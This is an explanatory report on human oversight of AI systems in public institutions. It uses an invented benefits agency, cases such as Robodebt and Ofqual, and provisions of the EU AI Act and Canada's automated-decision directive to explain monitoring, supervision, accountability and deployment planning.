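# Human oversight of AI in public institutions: monitoring, supervision and responsibility from planning to withdrawal

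## How a public institution comes to use an AI system, and who is involved

Public institutions use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort claims, score risks, draft decisions and answer the public's questions. Most rules on this use call for human oversight, which means all the work an institution assigns to people to reduce the risks of an AI system. Oversight includes monitoring, which is watching how a system behaves, and supervision, which is directing its use with the power to change an outcome.

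Australia and the UK both follow the OECD in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Automation in government predates this definition and often doesn't use AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2016 and 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax-office data and often produced debt notices that no one had properly checked. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, therefore covers systems with and without AI in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The difference matters less for oversight than one might expect, because staff can approve a wrong debt notice without checking it whether a fixed rule or a trained model produced it.

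### From the first idea to withdrawal

In the *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital rules for federal bodies, divides a system's life into three phases: discover, operate and retire. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers the same span, "from use case identification to retirement". Who does what is clearer if the phases are divided further into deciding whether to use a system, designing or buying it, testing, a pilot, routine use, change and withdrawal. These stages don't always happen in order, since a fault found in routine use can mean returning to the design.

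An institution starts by deciding whether it needs AI. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to describe their problem without referring to any technology, compare AI with non-AI alternatives and justify their choice with evidence. They must also count the full cost, including data, hosting, maintenance and skilled staff. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells departments to stay open to the possibility that an established technology would do the job better.

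The accountable official is the named senior person who must answer for the institution's use of the system, though the title varies from country to country. British departments nominate a "senior responsible owner" for each project. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* describes two posts in Australia. An "accountable official" answers for how an agency carries out the government's AI policy overall, and an "accountable use case owner" answers for one particular use, including its impact assessment and regular monitoring. The use case owner is closer to the British post. An agency may split either Australian post among several people, which makes it harder to find out who approved a system. The register that agencies must keep partly solves this. It records the owner's name, the system's life stage and its risk rating for each use that the policy covers, and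 agencies must share it with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The current version of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which the Digital Transformation Agency publishes, took effect on 15 December 2025.

The design or purchase stage usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, here the public institution, uses the system under its own authority. An institution that builds its own tool is both. The Digital Transformation Agency holds agencies to the same standard whether they build a system in-house or pay a contractor for it. The technical team does most of the work at this stage. It includes the data engineers, developers and testers who build or adapt the system, and later the operations staff who keep it running.

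Agencies must also design how people will supervise the system. The Australian standard requires them to define which situations a person must watch, which ones the system must pass up to a person, and when a person should take over control entirely. They must identify when a supervisor is likely to stop paying attention. Poor choices are hard to fix later because, for example, a case officer cannot override the system if nobody ordered an override function.

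In testing, the technical team measures how often the system gets things right. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires "controllability testing", which checks that people can exercise the control the design promises them, and trials with a range of end users in realistic scenarios. The case officer, the official who handles an individual case with the system's output on screen, often first sees the system during testing. Poor results at this stage should count against the system itself. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS advises institutions not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

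A pilot then tests the system on a small scale, with real cases and busy staff. Australian agencies must roll systems out in phases, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they stay able to restore the last stable version. British teams release two rounds of early trial versions, called "alpha" and "beta", and the UK Government suggests reassessing the risks after them.

Routine use involves the most people. Case officers work with the outputs every day. Operations staff watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time caused by changes in the data, the population or the rules. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor how people and the system work together as well as how the software performs. This is sensible because a sound tool does no good if staff ignore it. Auditors who are not involved in the daily work check the arrangement. They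 may come from inside or outside the institution, and the EDPS suggests using both, with regular internal audits of decision logs and an independent audit of the technology and the people running it.

The person the decision is about is also involved, but may never learn that a system played a part in it. That person has no oversight duty and usually cannot see how the system works, but does know the facts of the case. The EDPS points out that affected people can often see what developers and auditors cannot. To act on what they see, they need to know that the system exists and where to complain, so the UK Government tells departments to inform people when AI is used and to offer clear routes of appeal.

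AI systems can change after they are audited, for example when the provider replaces the model or parliament changes the benefit rules. The UK Government lists an update to the underlying model as one reason to reassess risks. The EDPS wants institutions to review their oversight arrangements at the same time, because a change in the system's logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to track versions of the data and the model, so that they can later work out what state the system was in when it contributed to a decision. They may need this record for an appeal heard a year later, when that version of the system is no longer in use.

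Withdrawing an AI system also takes planning. Australian agencies must work out what depends on the system, tell the people affected, shut it down securely and keep the records for future audits and inquiries. The UK Government also asks for contingency plans to keep essential services going if a department has to stop a system suddenly.

The relative importance of the stages is debatable. The EDPS considers oversight during live operation potentially the most consequential, since a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This is possible for a benefit claim that can wait a day, but a chatbot answers at once, so the UK Government asks for human control at other points, through full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. Even where live review is possible, reviewers depend on decisions others made months earlier about screens, staffing and authority.

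### A benefits agency

The worked example is an invented benefits agency that handles 10,000 claims a month, 500 of which contain errors. Its AI tool flags 1,000 claims as suspect. Of these, 300 contain errors and 700 do not. The tool misses the other 200 claims with errors.

| Claims per month | Faulty | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
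| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Five case officers review only the flagged claims. Together they have 700 working hours a month, an average of 42 minutes per claim.

The tool is somewhat useful. An officer who picked claims at random would find an error in one of every twenty. The error rate is three in ten among flagged claims and about one in 45 among unflagged claims. But seven in ten flags are false alarms, so about one in fourteen people with a correct claim comes under review each month. The tool also misses 200 faulty claims, which no case officer reviews.

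### Decision support and solely automated decisions

A decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends, while a person formally takes the decision. A decision is solely automated if the institution takes it without meaningful human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites 2018 guidelines on the EU's data protection law under which an organisation cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's result and has no actual influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

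Inspecting the software alone therefore cannot show which kind of decision an institution is making, because the same score can support one official's judgment and replace another's.

The benefits agency uses its tool both to support decisions and to make them. For the 1,000 flagged claims, the tool is decision support, provided that case officers actually consider each claim. The other 9,000 go through without an officer looking at them, so the absence of a flag decides the outcome. If a manager told the public that "our staff make the decisions", that would be true of only a tenth of the claims.

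### In the loop, on the loop, in command, out of the loop

Official documents often use a few labels to describe human involvement. The "loop" in most of them is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and something happens as a result. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, name three of these labels as ways to achieve oversight, and AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* explains them. With a human in the loop, a person may have to approve each decision before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, people watch the system's behaviour and outputs as it runs. A human in command shapes how the institution uses and evaluates the system over time, considering its wider goals and effects. A fourth label, out of the loop, covers systems that act without direct human involvement, according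 to the glossary of the software company t2informatik.

All four descriptions can apply to the benefits agency at once. Its case officers are in the loop for flagged claims and out of it for the rest. A member of the technical team is on the loop if they watch the tool's daily output and can step in when something looks wrong. The accountable official is in command because they decide whether the agency should use the tool and for what. Whether the system has a human in the loop therefore depends on which person and which claims the question is about.

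Writers do not agree on the definitions either. datacraft's *Human oversight* counts intervention during a system's design as "on the loop", which is much broader than monitoring the system while it runs. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve the term for low-risk systems. Their example of a human "in command" is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which most people would call "in the loop". Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use that term more broadly, for designs that include human oversight, intervention and collaboration in general. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". A contract that asks only for "a human in the loop" therefore leaves the human's role largely undefined.

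Better definitions would help, but the labels would still describe only where a person stands in relation to the system, not what that person can do there. The EDPS describes a case from Poland's public employment service, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers saw the result and had formal authority to change it, so on paper they were in the loop. In practice, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the algorithm's category. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

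DLA Piper, a law firm, also warns that a governance document can keep a person "in the loop" while the workflow gives that person little time or information. At the benefits agency, the five case officers would count as in the loop whether they had 42 minutes for each flagged claim or four, and even if a manager never let them reject a flag.

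## What monitoring and supervision mean, and how they differ

Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour, outputs or effects, in single cases or in total, and comparing them with a benchmark such as a maximum error rate, a legal standard or a professional norm. It does not by itself include the power to change anything. Supervision means directing a system's use, with an assigned duty to judge its outputs and the authority to approve, correct or stop them. Supervisors have to do some monitoring, since they cannot judge an output without looking at it, but a person can monitor a system without supervising it.

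At the benefits agency, a technical team member who tracks the daily number of flags is monitoring the tool. A case officer who checks a flagged claim against the claimant's payslips and rejects the flag is supervising the tool. Rejecting the flag is an override, which means replacing or disregarding the system's output in one case. An override is one kind of intervention, which is any act that changes an output, a decision or the system itself.

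However, researchers and regulators give these words different meanings, and "oversight" can be the strongest term in one field and the weakest in another.

### Oversight as monitoring plus intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into two activities, monitoring and intervening. Its framework came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The paper describes oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that the institution names people for the role, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. An employee who happens to notice a fault is not exercising oversight in this sense.

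Not everyone at the seminar used the word so strictly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University on "everyday oversight", in which users investigate and publicise a system's failures on their own initiative. Eslami argued that users often find harms that formal audits miss. That may well be true, but an institution cannot rely on volunteers, so the stricter definition is more useful for deciding who must do what.

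Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch the system as it runs and halt, change or override individual outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in this layer. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system, or change the way staff work with it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer reads patient reports and orders that the system be retrained.

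It makes more sense to treat the three layers as jobs that can overlap than as stages in time. Real-time and systemic oversight differ in how many cases people look at and how soon they act, while compliance oversight differs from both in its reason for acting. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time work too, yet their example of a compliance officer who orders retraining looks slow and systemic. One person can also do several of these jobs, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong result and then reports the pattern to the developers.

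They define intervention broadly, to include correcting an output, halting a process, redesigning a system, flagging a case or passing a decision up to someone else. On the narrower definition given above, a warning is not an intervention, because nothing changes until somebody with authority acts on it. A person who can only send warnings can therefore intervene under the broad definition but not under the narrower one.

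### Supervision as the umbrella term

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reverses this usage, with supervision as a convenient collective term for control and oversight. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, for example through limits written into the software or a requirement that a person approve each action. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to prevent the next one. Examples include appeals to a human reviewer and accident reports.

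Manheim and Homewood's timing rule doesn't hold throughout. They describe "active oversight", in which people watch a system in real time and step in, although the rule assigns real time to control. They also count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, as oversight, even though it comes before anything has gone wrong. They explain that preventive oversight of this kind is useful only with control, because somebody has to fix the weaknesses the testers find or limit what the system may do. The more stable difference in their scheme therefore seems to be between finding a problem and acting on it, which brings them closer to Gaube and colleagues than their vocabulary suggests.

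The EDPS uses "supervision" in a much narrower sense, to mean the real-time oversight of systems in live use. The supervisor must have the training to supervise the system and enough authority to override its decisions. The definition above is close to this, but it also covers supervision away from the live case. An accountable official who suspends the benefits tool after a bad quarter is supervising it, even though they are not reviewing a claim. The EDPS also uses the term more broadly at times. When it recommends rotating the people in "supervision roles", its examples are auditors and review panels, who often work after the event.

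### An older version of the problem

Research on company boards encountered the same confusion before AI made it urgent. *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (Cullen and Brennan, 2017) draws on 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds. Such a fund is usually a company with its own board but no employees. The firm that launches it, the promoter, picks the directors and in practice also chooses the investment managers. The promoter tends to make decisions to merge or close a fund before they reach the board for ratification. The directors did not describe their role as control, and one disliked the word because it suggests "we have more power than we do".

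Cullen and Brennan sort the terms by whether people observe directly or from a distance, and whether they can act directly on what they see.

| | No direct action | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Monitoring | Control |
| Indirect observation | Oversight | Shareholder activism |

Shareholders are an example of control with little observation, because they see little of the managers' work but can vote against a pay plan or, in a fund, take their money out. Some observation must always come before control, but it need not lead to control.

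Oversight is the weakest activity in this scheme, because the fund directors watch from a distance and can get results only through another party. In AI policy, "human oversight" is the broad term and usually includes the power to stop the system. An official with a background in corporate governance could therefore expect very little from it. Manheim and Homewood build on this research but summarise oversight more loosely, as indirect observation "with or without subsequent intervention", whereas Cullen and Brennan rule out direct action altogether.

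"Monitoring" was no clearer. Among the older definitions that Cullen and Brennan collected, one from 1976 includes controlling people through budgets and pay, one from 1997 covers only observation, and one from 2013 adds ensuring that somebody takes corrective action.

### The same law in four languages

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 72 requires monitoring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems under Annex I, which deals with regulated products.

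| Language | Article 14 | Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| English | human oversight | post-market monitoring |
| French | contrôle humain | surveillance après commercialisation |
| German | menschliche Aufsicht | Beobachtung nach dem Inverkehrbringen |
| Spanish | supervisión humana | vigilancia poscomercialización |

The terms in the first column have broad meanings, so the differences between them may matter little. The French "contrôle" looks stronger than "oversight" but often means only a check, such as a ticket inspection. German speakers use "Aufsicht" both for watching children in a playground and for regulating banks. The Spanish "supervisión" resembles the English "supervision", but lawyers also use it for the work of regulators. Cotino Hueso, in *La supervisión del cumplimiento del Reglamento de inteligencia artificial*, applies it to the authorities that check whether companies obey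 the Act.

Official bodies also depart from the Act's wording. AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, calls the subject of Article 14 "vigilancia humana" in its Spanish guide and "human oversight" in the English edition. The Spanish text of the Act uses "vigilancia" for monitoring, so a Spanish official who reads the guide beside the Act will find the same word used for two different duties.

The table shows that the Act names the two duties separately in all four languages. The differences in wording do not show that a French agency has a stronger duty to its citizens to control AI than a German one, because all the language versions are equally binding and courts read them together in light of the law's purpose.

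The duties in Articles 72 and 14 differ mainly in who carries them out and for what purpose. Article 72, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. Some of the data may come from deployers. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor the system as well as intervene, so both duties involve monitoring.

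Article 14 also covers less than its title, "Human oversight", means in everyday use. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed many ways of involving people, including having a person re-examine a result after someone contests it. The Act's oversight duty covers only some of these, because the oversight must take place while the system is in use and the overseer must be able to intervene in its operation.

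### Four tests

Because the labels "monitoring" and "supervision" are used inconsistently, it is safer to ask what a person's role involves. The competing definitions together suggest four questions: what the person observes, when they observe it, what power they have to act, and what duty they are under.

A person may observe single cases or a pattern across many. A working group in Langer and colleagues' report discussed platforms that match applicants to jobs. A reviewer who reads one match may notice that the applicant lacks a required licence. Long-term discrimination is harder to see in single matches, because each can look reasonable by itself. Similarly, the benefits agency's case officers who study flagged claims learn nothing about the faulty claims that the tool misses.

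The most important difference in timing is whether the person reviews the output before or after it affects someone. Later review can be enough where the institution can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which stop some fraudulent payments as they happen and reverse others afterwards. A benefits agency can also repay money it wrongly withheld, but that may not help a claimant who has already lost a flat. Timely review doesn't always require constant attention. Another of the Dagstuhl working groups considered a remote operator responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles, who attends to a vehicle only when it signals for help. This arrangement fails if the vehicle doesn't detect that something is wrong.

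A person overseeing a system may only be able to tell someone else about a problem, or may have the power to change one output or shut down the whole system. Formal permission isn't enough by itself, as the example of the Polish employment advisers showed.

Finally, the institution must have given the person the task. An electrician who can stop the tool by cutting power to the agency's servers is not a supervisor, because nobody has asked them to judge its outputs.

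Supervision and monitoring differ in the power and duty they give a person. Both can cover single cases or patterns, and both can happen early or late. The choice of what to observe and when determines which errors a person can find and whether there is still time to prevent harm.

### Four hard examples

Four roles at the benefits agency are harder to classify than they look.

| Role | What the person observes | When | Power | Duty | Classification |
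|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who watches a dashboard but cannot stop the tool | Patterns | During use | To report | To watch and report | Monitoring |
| Officer who approves every flag unread | Nothing | Before the decision | To reject the flag | To judge each claim | Supervision on paper only |
| Auditor who samples decisions | Past cases and patterns | After the decision takes effect | To recommend changes | To check and report | Monitoring |
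| Automatic alert that nobody has to answer | No person observes | During use | None | None | Neither |

The analyst may know more about the tool than anyone else at the agency. If the number of flags suddenly doubles, the analyst will probably notice first, but can only tell the accountable official and wait. Gaube and colleagues would count that report as an intervention. The arrangement can work well if the official has to respond, but fails otherwise. The EDPS describes such a failure at Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The benefits agency could make its analyst a supervisor by adding the authority to pause the tool and the duty to decide when to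 do so.

The officer who approves everything has the opposite problem, with the authority and the duty but doing none of the work. Each of the agency's five officers receives an average of 200 flagged claims a month. About 140 of these claims are correct, and an officer who approves every flag treats them all as faulty. A very high approval rate might be innocent if the tool were more accurate, but here it is strong evidence that the officer isn't checking. Manheim and Homewood write that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

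Performance targets, as well as laziness, can explain why an officer does not override an automated decision. In the Robodebt scheme, according to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued. The agency should therefore look at its own targets before it blames the officer.

The auditor checks decisions after they have taken effect, but can examine claims that no case officer reviews. A random sample of 90 unflagged claims would contain two faulty ones on average, and these would be the first direct evidence of what the tool misses. The EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time a case is sampled, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. An auditor who can order the agency to reopen a decision is also supervising, though too late to prevent the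 original mistake.

The sources also use different terms for the auditor's work. Manheim and Homewood would call it oversight, not control. Gaube and colleagues would probably place it in the systemic or the compliance layer. The EDPS includes sampling among its practical approaches to oversight, although it mainly discusses real-time oversight.

The alert is the easiest to mistake for a safeguard because it works as designed. For example, the software might detect an unusual rise in flags and send a message to a shared mailbox that nobody has to read. Manheim and Homewood count anomaly detection as a form of oversight, but they assume that the alert reaches people who can then intervene. Gaube and colleagues' framework requires people in the oversight layer and treats technology as optional. The agency has assigned no one to the alert, so it only produces a record from which a later inquiry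 could conclude that the agency had the information and did nothing. The agency would have monitoring if it named someone to read the messages, and supervision if that person also had to judge what the tool is doing and could stop it.

### Is the difference only verbal?

A sceptic could object that none of this changes what anyone does, and would be right about the words themselves. If the analyst can't stop the tool, it makes no difference whether the job is called "supervision" or "monitoring". An agency could swap the two terms throughout its rules and lose nothing, provided that everyone knew about the swap.

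In practice, people rely on the labels without checking what the overseer can do. Cullen and Brennan call the result an "expectations gap". Investors who believe that a fund's board controls the fund may not use their own powers because they assume someone else is protecting them. Regulators may write rules for a role that the board cannot perform. The same could happen at the benefits agency if the accountable official reads "supervised by the technical team" and assumes that somebody will stop the tool when it goes wrong. The label can also matter legally. On Lauber-Rönsberg's reading of Article 14, an agency whose only overseer was the dashboard analyst would not meet the requirement, because the analyst cannot intervene.

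Manheim and Homewood raise a harder problem with their own distinction between control and oversight: it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. They imagine an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector is outside it and corrects its results afterwards, which is oversight. If the system is the whole factory, the inspector is part of it and stops bad products before they leave, which is control. The inspector does the same work either way, and management decides where to draw the boundary.

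The benefits agency can also draw its boundary around the tool alone or around the tool and the case officers together. In the first case the officers correct outputs that already exist, and in the second they prevent wrong decisions. This choice affects the four tests less. Either way, an officer looks at a single claim, has the power to reject the flag and has a duty to judge it. Only the timing seems to change, and even that stays the same if the agency measures time from when a decision affects the claimant rather than from when the software produces a score.

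The choice of boundary still influences what managers measure, and Manheim and Homewood deny that it is purely semantic. An agency that looks only at the tool will count 700 false alarms and 200 missed claims a month. An agency that includes the officers has to find out how many of those false alarms get past the officers' review and reach claimants as wrong decisions, so it would need to test its officers as well as its software.

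The distinction can only be so precise, because power comes in degrees. An analyst whose advice the accountable official always follows may have more influence than an officer who is afraid to use an override. Cullen and Brennan found that directors similarly blurred monitoring and oversight when they spoke, though they did not blur either with control. An institution can deal with most borderline roles by writing down the answers to the four questions for each person, including what that person may do without asking anyone else. In a comparable exercise, Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds for a hiring system and found that the design had two official overseers and a risk that responsibility would be spread between them.

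## What people must decide before a system is used

Before a case officer at the benefits agency opens the first flagged claim, other people have decided what the tool may settle by itself, what the officer sees on screen, what the software records and who can switch it off. Changing any of this later usually takes a new contract, a software update or more staff, and an officer handling a claim cannot order any of these.

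### Choices that limit later supervision

Institutions deciding whether to use AI at all should consider how much staff time it will take to supervise. The agency's five officers have 42 minutes for each flagged claim because the tool flags 1,000 claims a month. Such tools usually give each claim a score and flag those above a threshold. If the agency lowered the threshold until the tool flagged 2,000 claims a month, the officers would have 21 minutes for each. The tool would probably catch some of the 200 faulty claims it now misses, so neither setting is obviously right. But an agency that cannot staff a proper review at any useful threshold has a good reason not to buy the tool.

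The agency must also decide what the tool may settle without an officer. Here the tool pays unflagged claims automatically and sends flagged ones to an officer. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that the law should set out a system's capabilities in some detail before an authority uses it. This would make it harder for an agency to buy a tool that flags claims and later let it reject them. It would also slow harmless changes, since somebody would have to amend the rules each time.

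How well an officer can check a result depends largely on what the screen shows. If it shows only the words "high risk", the officer must either investigate the whole claim or trust the tool. If it shows that the declared income differs from a payslip, the officer can compare the two in minutes. Galetta and Hofmann consider detailed reasons a precondition for any kind of human review, especially reasons that cover the information and data behind a decision.

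A screen can also show too little when the tool only summarises, because an official who reads only the summary cannot notice what is missing from it. The UK Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search policy documents, while officials still decide the claims. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) warns that inaccurate information could enter decisions through these tools and finds the safeguards inadequate. The group campaigns on digital rights, and its legal opinion is not a court ruling.

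Logs are easy to neglect because nobody needs them on the first day. If the benefits agency stores scores only for flagged claims, it cannot tell later whether the faulty claims it missed scored just below the threshold or far below it. The agency must also decide who may stop the tool and how claims will be handled while it is off. Without a fallback, 10,000 claims a month would wait for five officers, and the person with the power to stop the tool would be very reluctant to do so.

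### Article 14: what the design must allow

The EU's AI Act makes several of these choices legal duties. Article 14, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things. One concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The right-hand column shows what each of the five could mean at the benefits agency.

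| What the overseer must be able to do | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | Officers know that the tool misses 200 faulty claims a month |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and screen design remind officers that the tool is often wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Officers know that three in ten flagged claims contain errors, and that a flag does not prove fraud |
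| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer can clear a flagged claim |
| Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | A named person can halt the tool, and claims then go to a manual queue |

The design must give people these abilities, but a system can meet the requirement even if its overseers rarely use them. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the weakest of the five, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. The Act requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue about how fully it must provide each one.

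Before a system goes on the market or into service, the provider must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. An agency can add its own measures later, but it may depend on the provider for any that require changes to the software. It should therefore study the instructions for use before it signs a contract. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups. This matters at the benefits agency because a tool that is right about three flags in ten overall could be right much less often for some groups, such as self-employed claimants.

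Article 14 specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. For a benefits tool, the agency decides how many reviewers to use.

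### Article 26(2): who does the overseeing

Even a well-designed override is useless if the person at the screen doesn't understand it or is afraid to use it. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets no minimum for any of these and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It doesn't cover time either, unless "support" includes it. The benefits agency could give its officers excellent training and full authority and still leave them only four minutes per claim, so it needs to set a workload limit itself.

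The EU weakened a related duty in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills to make informed use of AI. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) did not change, so an agency cannot use the weaker general duty to excuse an overseer who lacks the necessary training.

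Two other parts of Article 26 affect planning. If the Act requires a high-risk system to be registered in the EU's database, a public authority may not use it unless it is registered. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a benefits agency whose claimants' appeals may be heard a year later. The agency should set a longer period before launch, because it cannot recover deleted logs, and check that period against data protection law.

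### Article 27: the impact assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a listed high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, except for systems in critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update the information when something changes.

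The part on oversight requires a description but no proof that the oversight works. The benefits agency could truthfully write that "five trained officers review every flagged claim", but this would tell the regulator very little. A more useful description would give the number of claims per officer (200) and the time per claim (42 minutes), name the person who can stop the tool, and state that no officer sees the other 9,000 claims.

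*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more strictly before it is used. By contrast, the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers so that they can sell the same system across the EU. On this reading, a member state could require its benefits agency to show that officers have enough time, but probably couldn't require the provider to redesign the screen.

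### When the EU duties begin

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. For Annex III uses such as the benefits tool, the date is now 2 December 2027. The regulation says the delay was needed because technical standards arrived late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note of 29 July, confirms that the change is in force.

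Public authorities have a separate date for systems that are already in use. For the benefits tool, the timetable is as follows.

| The tool's history | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| In service before 2 December 2027, with no significant design change after that date | By 2 August 2030 |
| In service before 2 December 2027, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
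| First of its type and model in service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 31 December 2030 as the date for public authorities' existing systems, but the binding date, set by the regulation, is 2 August 2030.

An agency that launches its tool in November 2027 could therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that launches a new type of tool a few weeks later. According to the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market or went into service. An agency that buys an unchanged model in 2028 may therefore also get the extra time if another customer bought that model in 2027. This is convenient for providers, but it gives agencies a reason to hurry a system into use before they have settled how to supervise it. Data protection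 law already limits solely automated decisions.

### Canada: more scrutiny for higher impact

Article 27 requires the same six descriptions for every system it covers. Canada's federal government instead varies its requirements with the expected harm. The EDPS recommends the same approach in general terms, with formal, fail-safe oversight for high-risk uses and lighter arrangements for the rest.

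Departments begin with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score, which places the project at one of four impact levels. The levels differ in how long the effects of a decision last and whether those effects are reversible.

The level then determines what the department must do under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025, after the Secretariat proposed amendments in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The table gives the main requirements of the April 2023 version, so departments should check the details against the current text.

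| April 2023 version | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief and reversible | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high, permanent and irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
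| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person takes the final decision | A person takes the final decision |

The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. At levels III and IV, the 2023 version also required specific points in the process where a person could intervene.

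Peer review means that qualified outsiders examine the system before launch. They could come from other government bodies, universities, non-governmental organisations or private firms, and the department had to publish their review or a plain-language summary. It could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends consulting affected groups at levels II to IV where possible. At the benefits agency, a reviewer from a claimants' organisation might ask how a false alarm affects someone who lives from one payment to the next, a question a software engineer could easily overlook.

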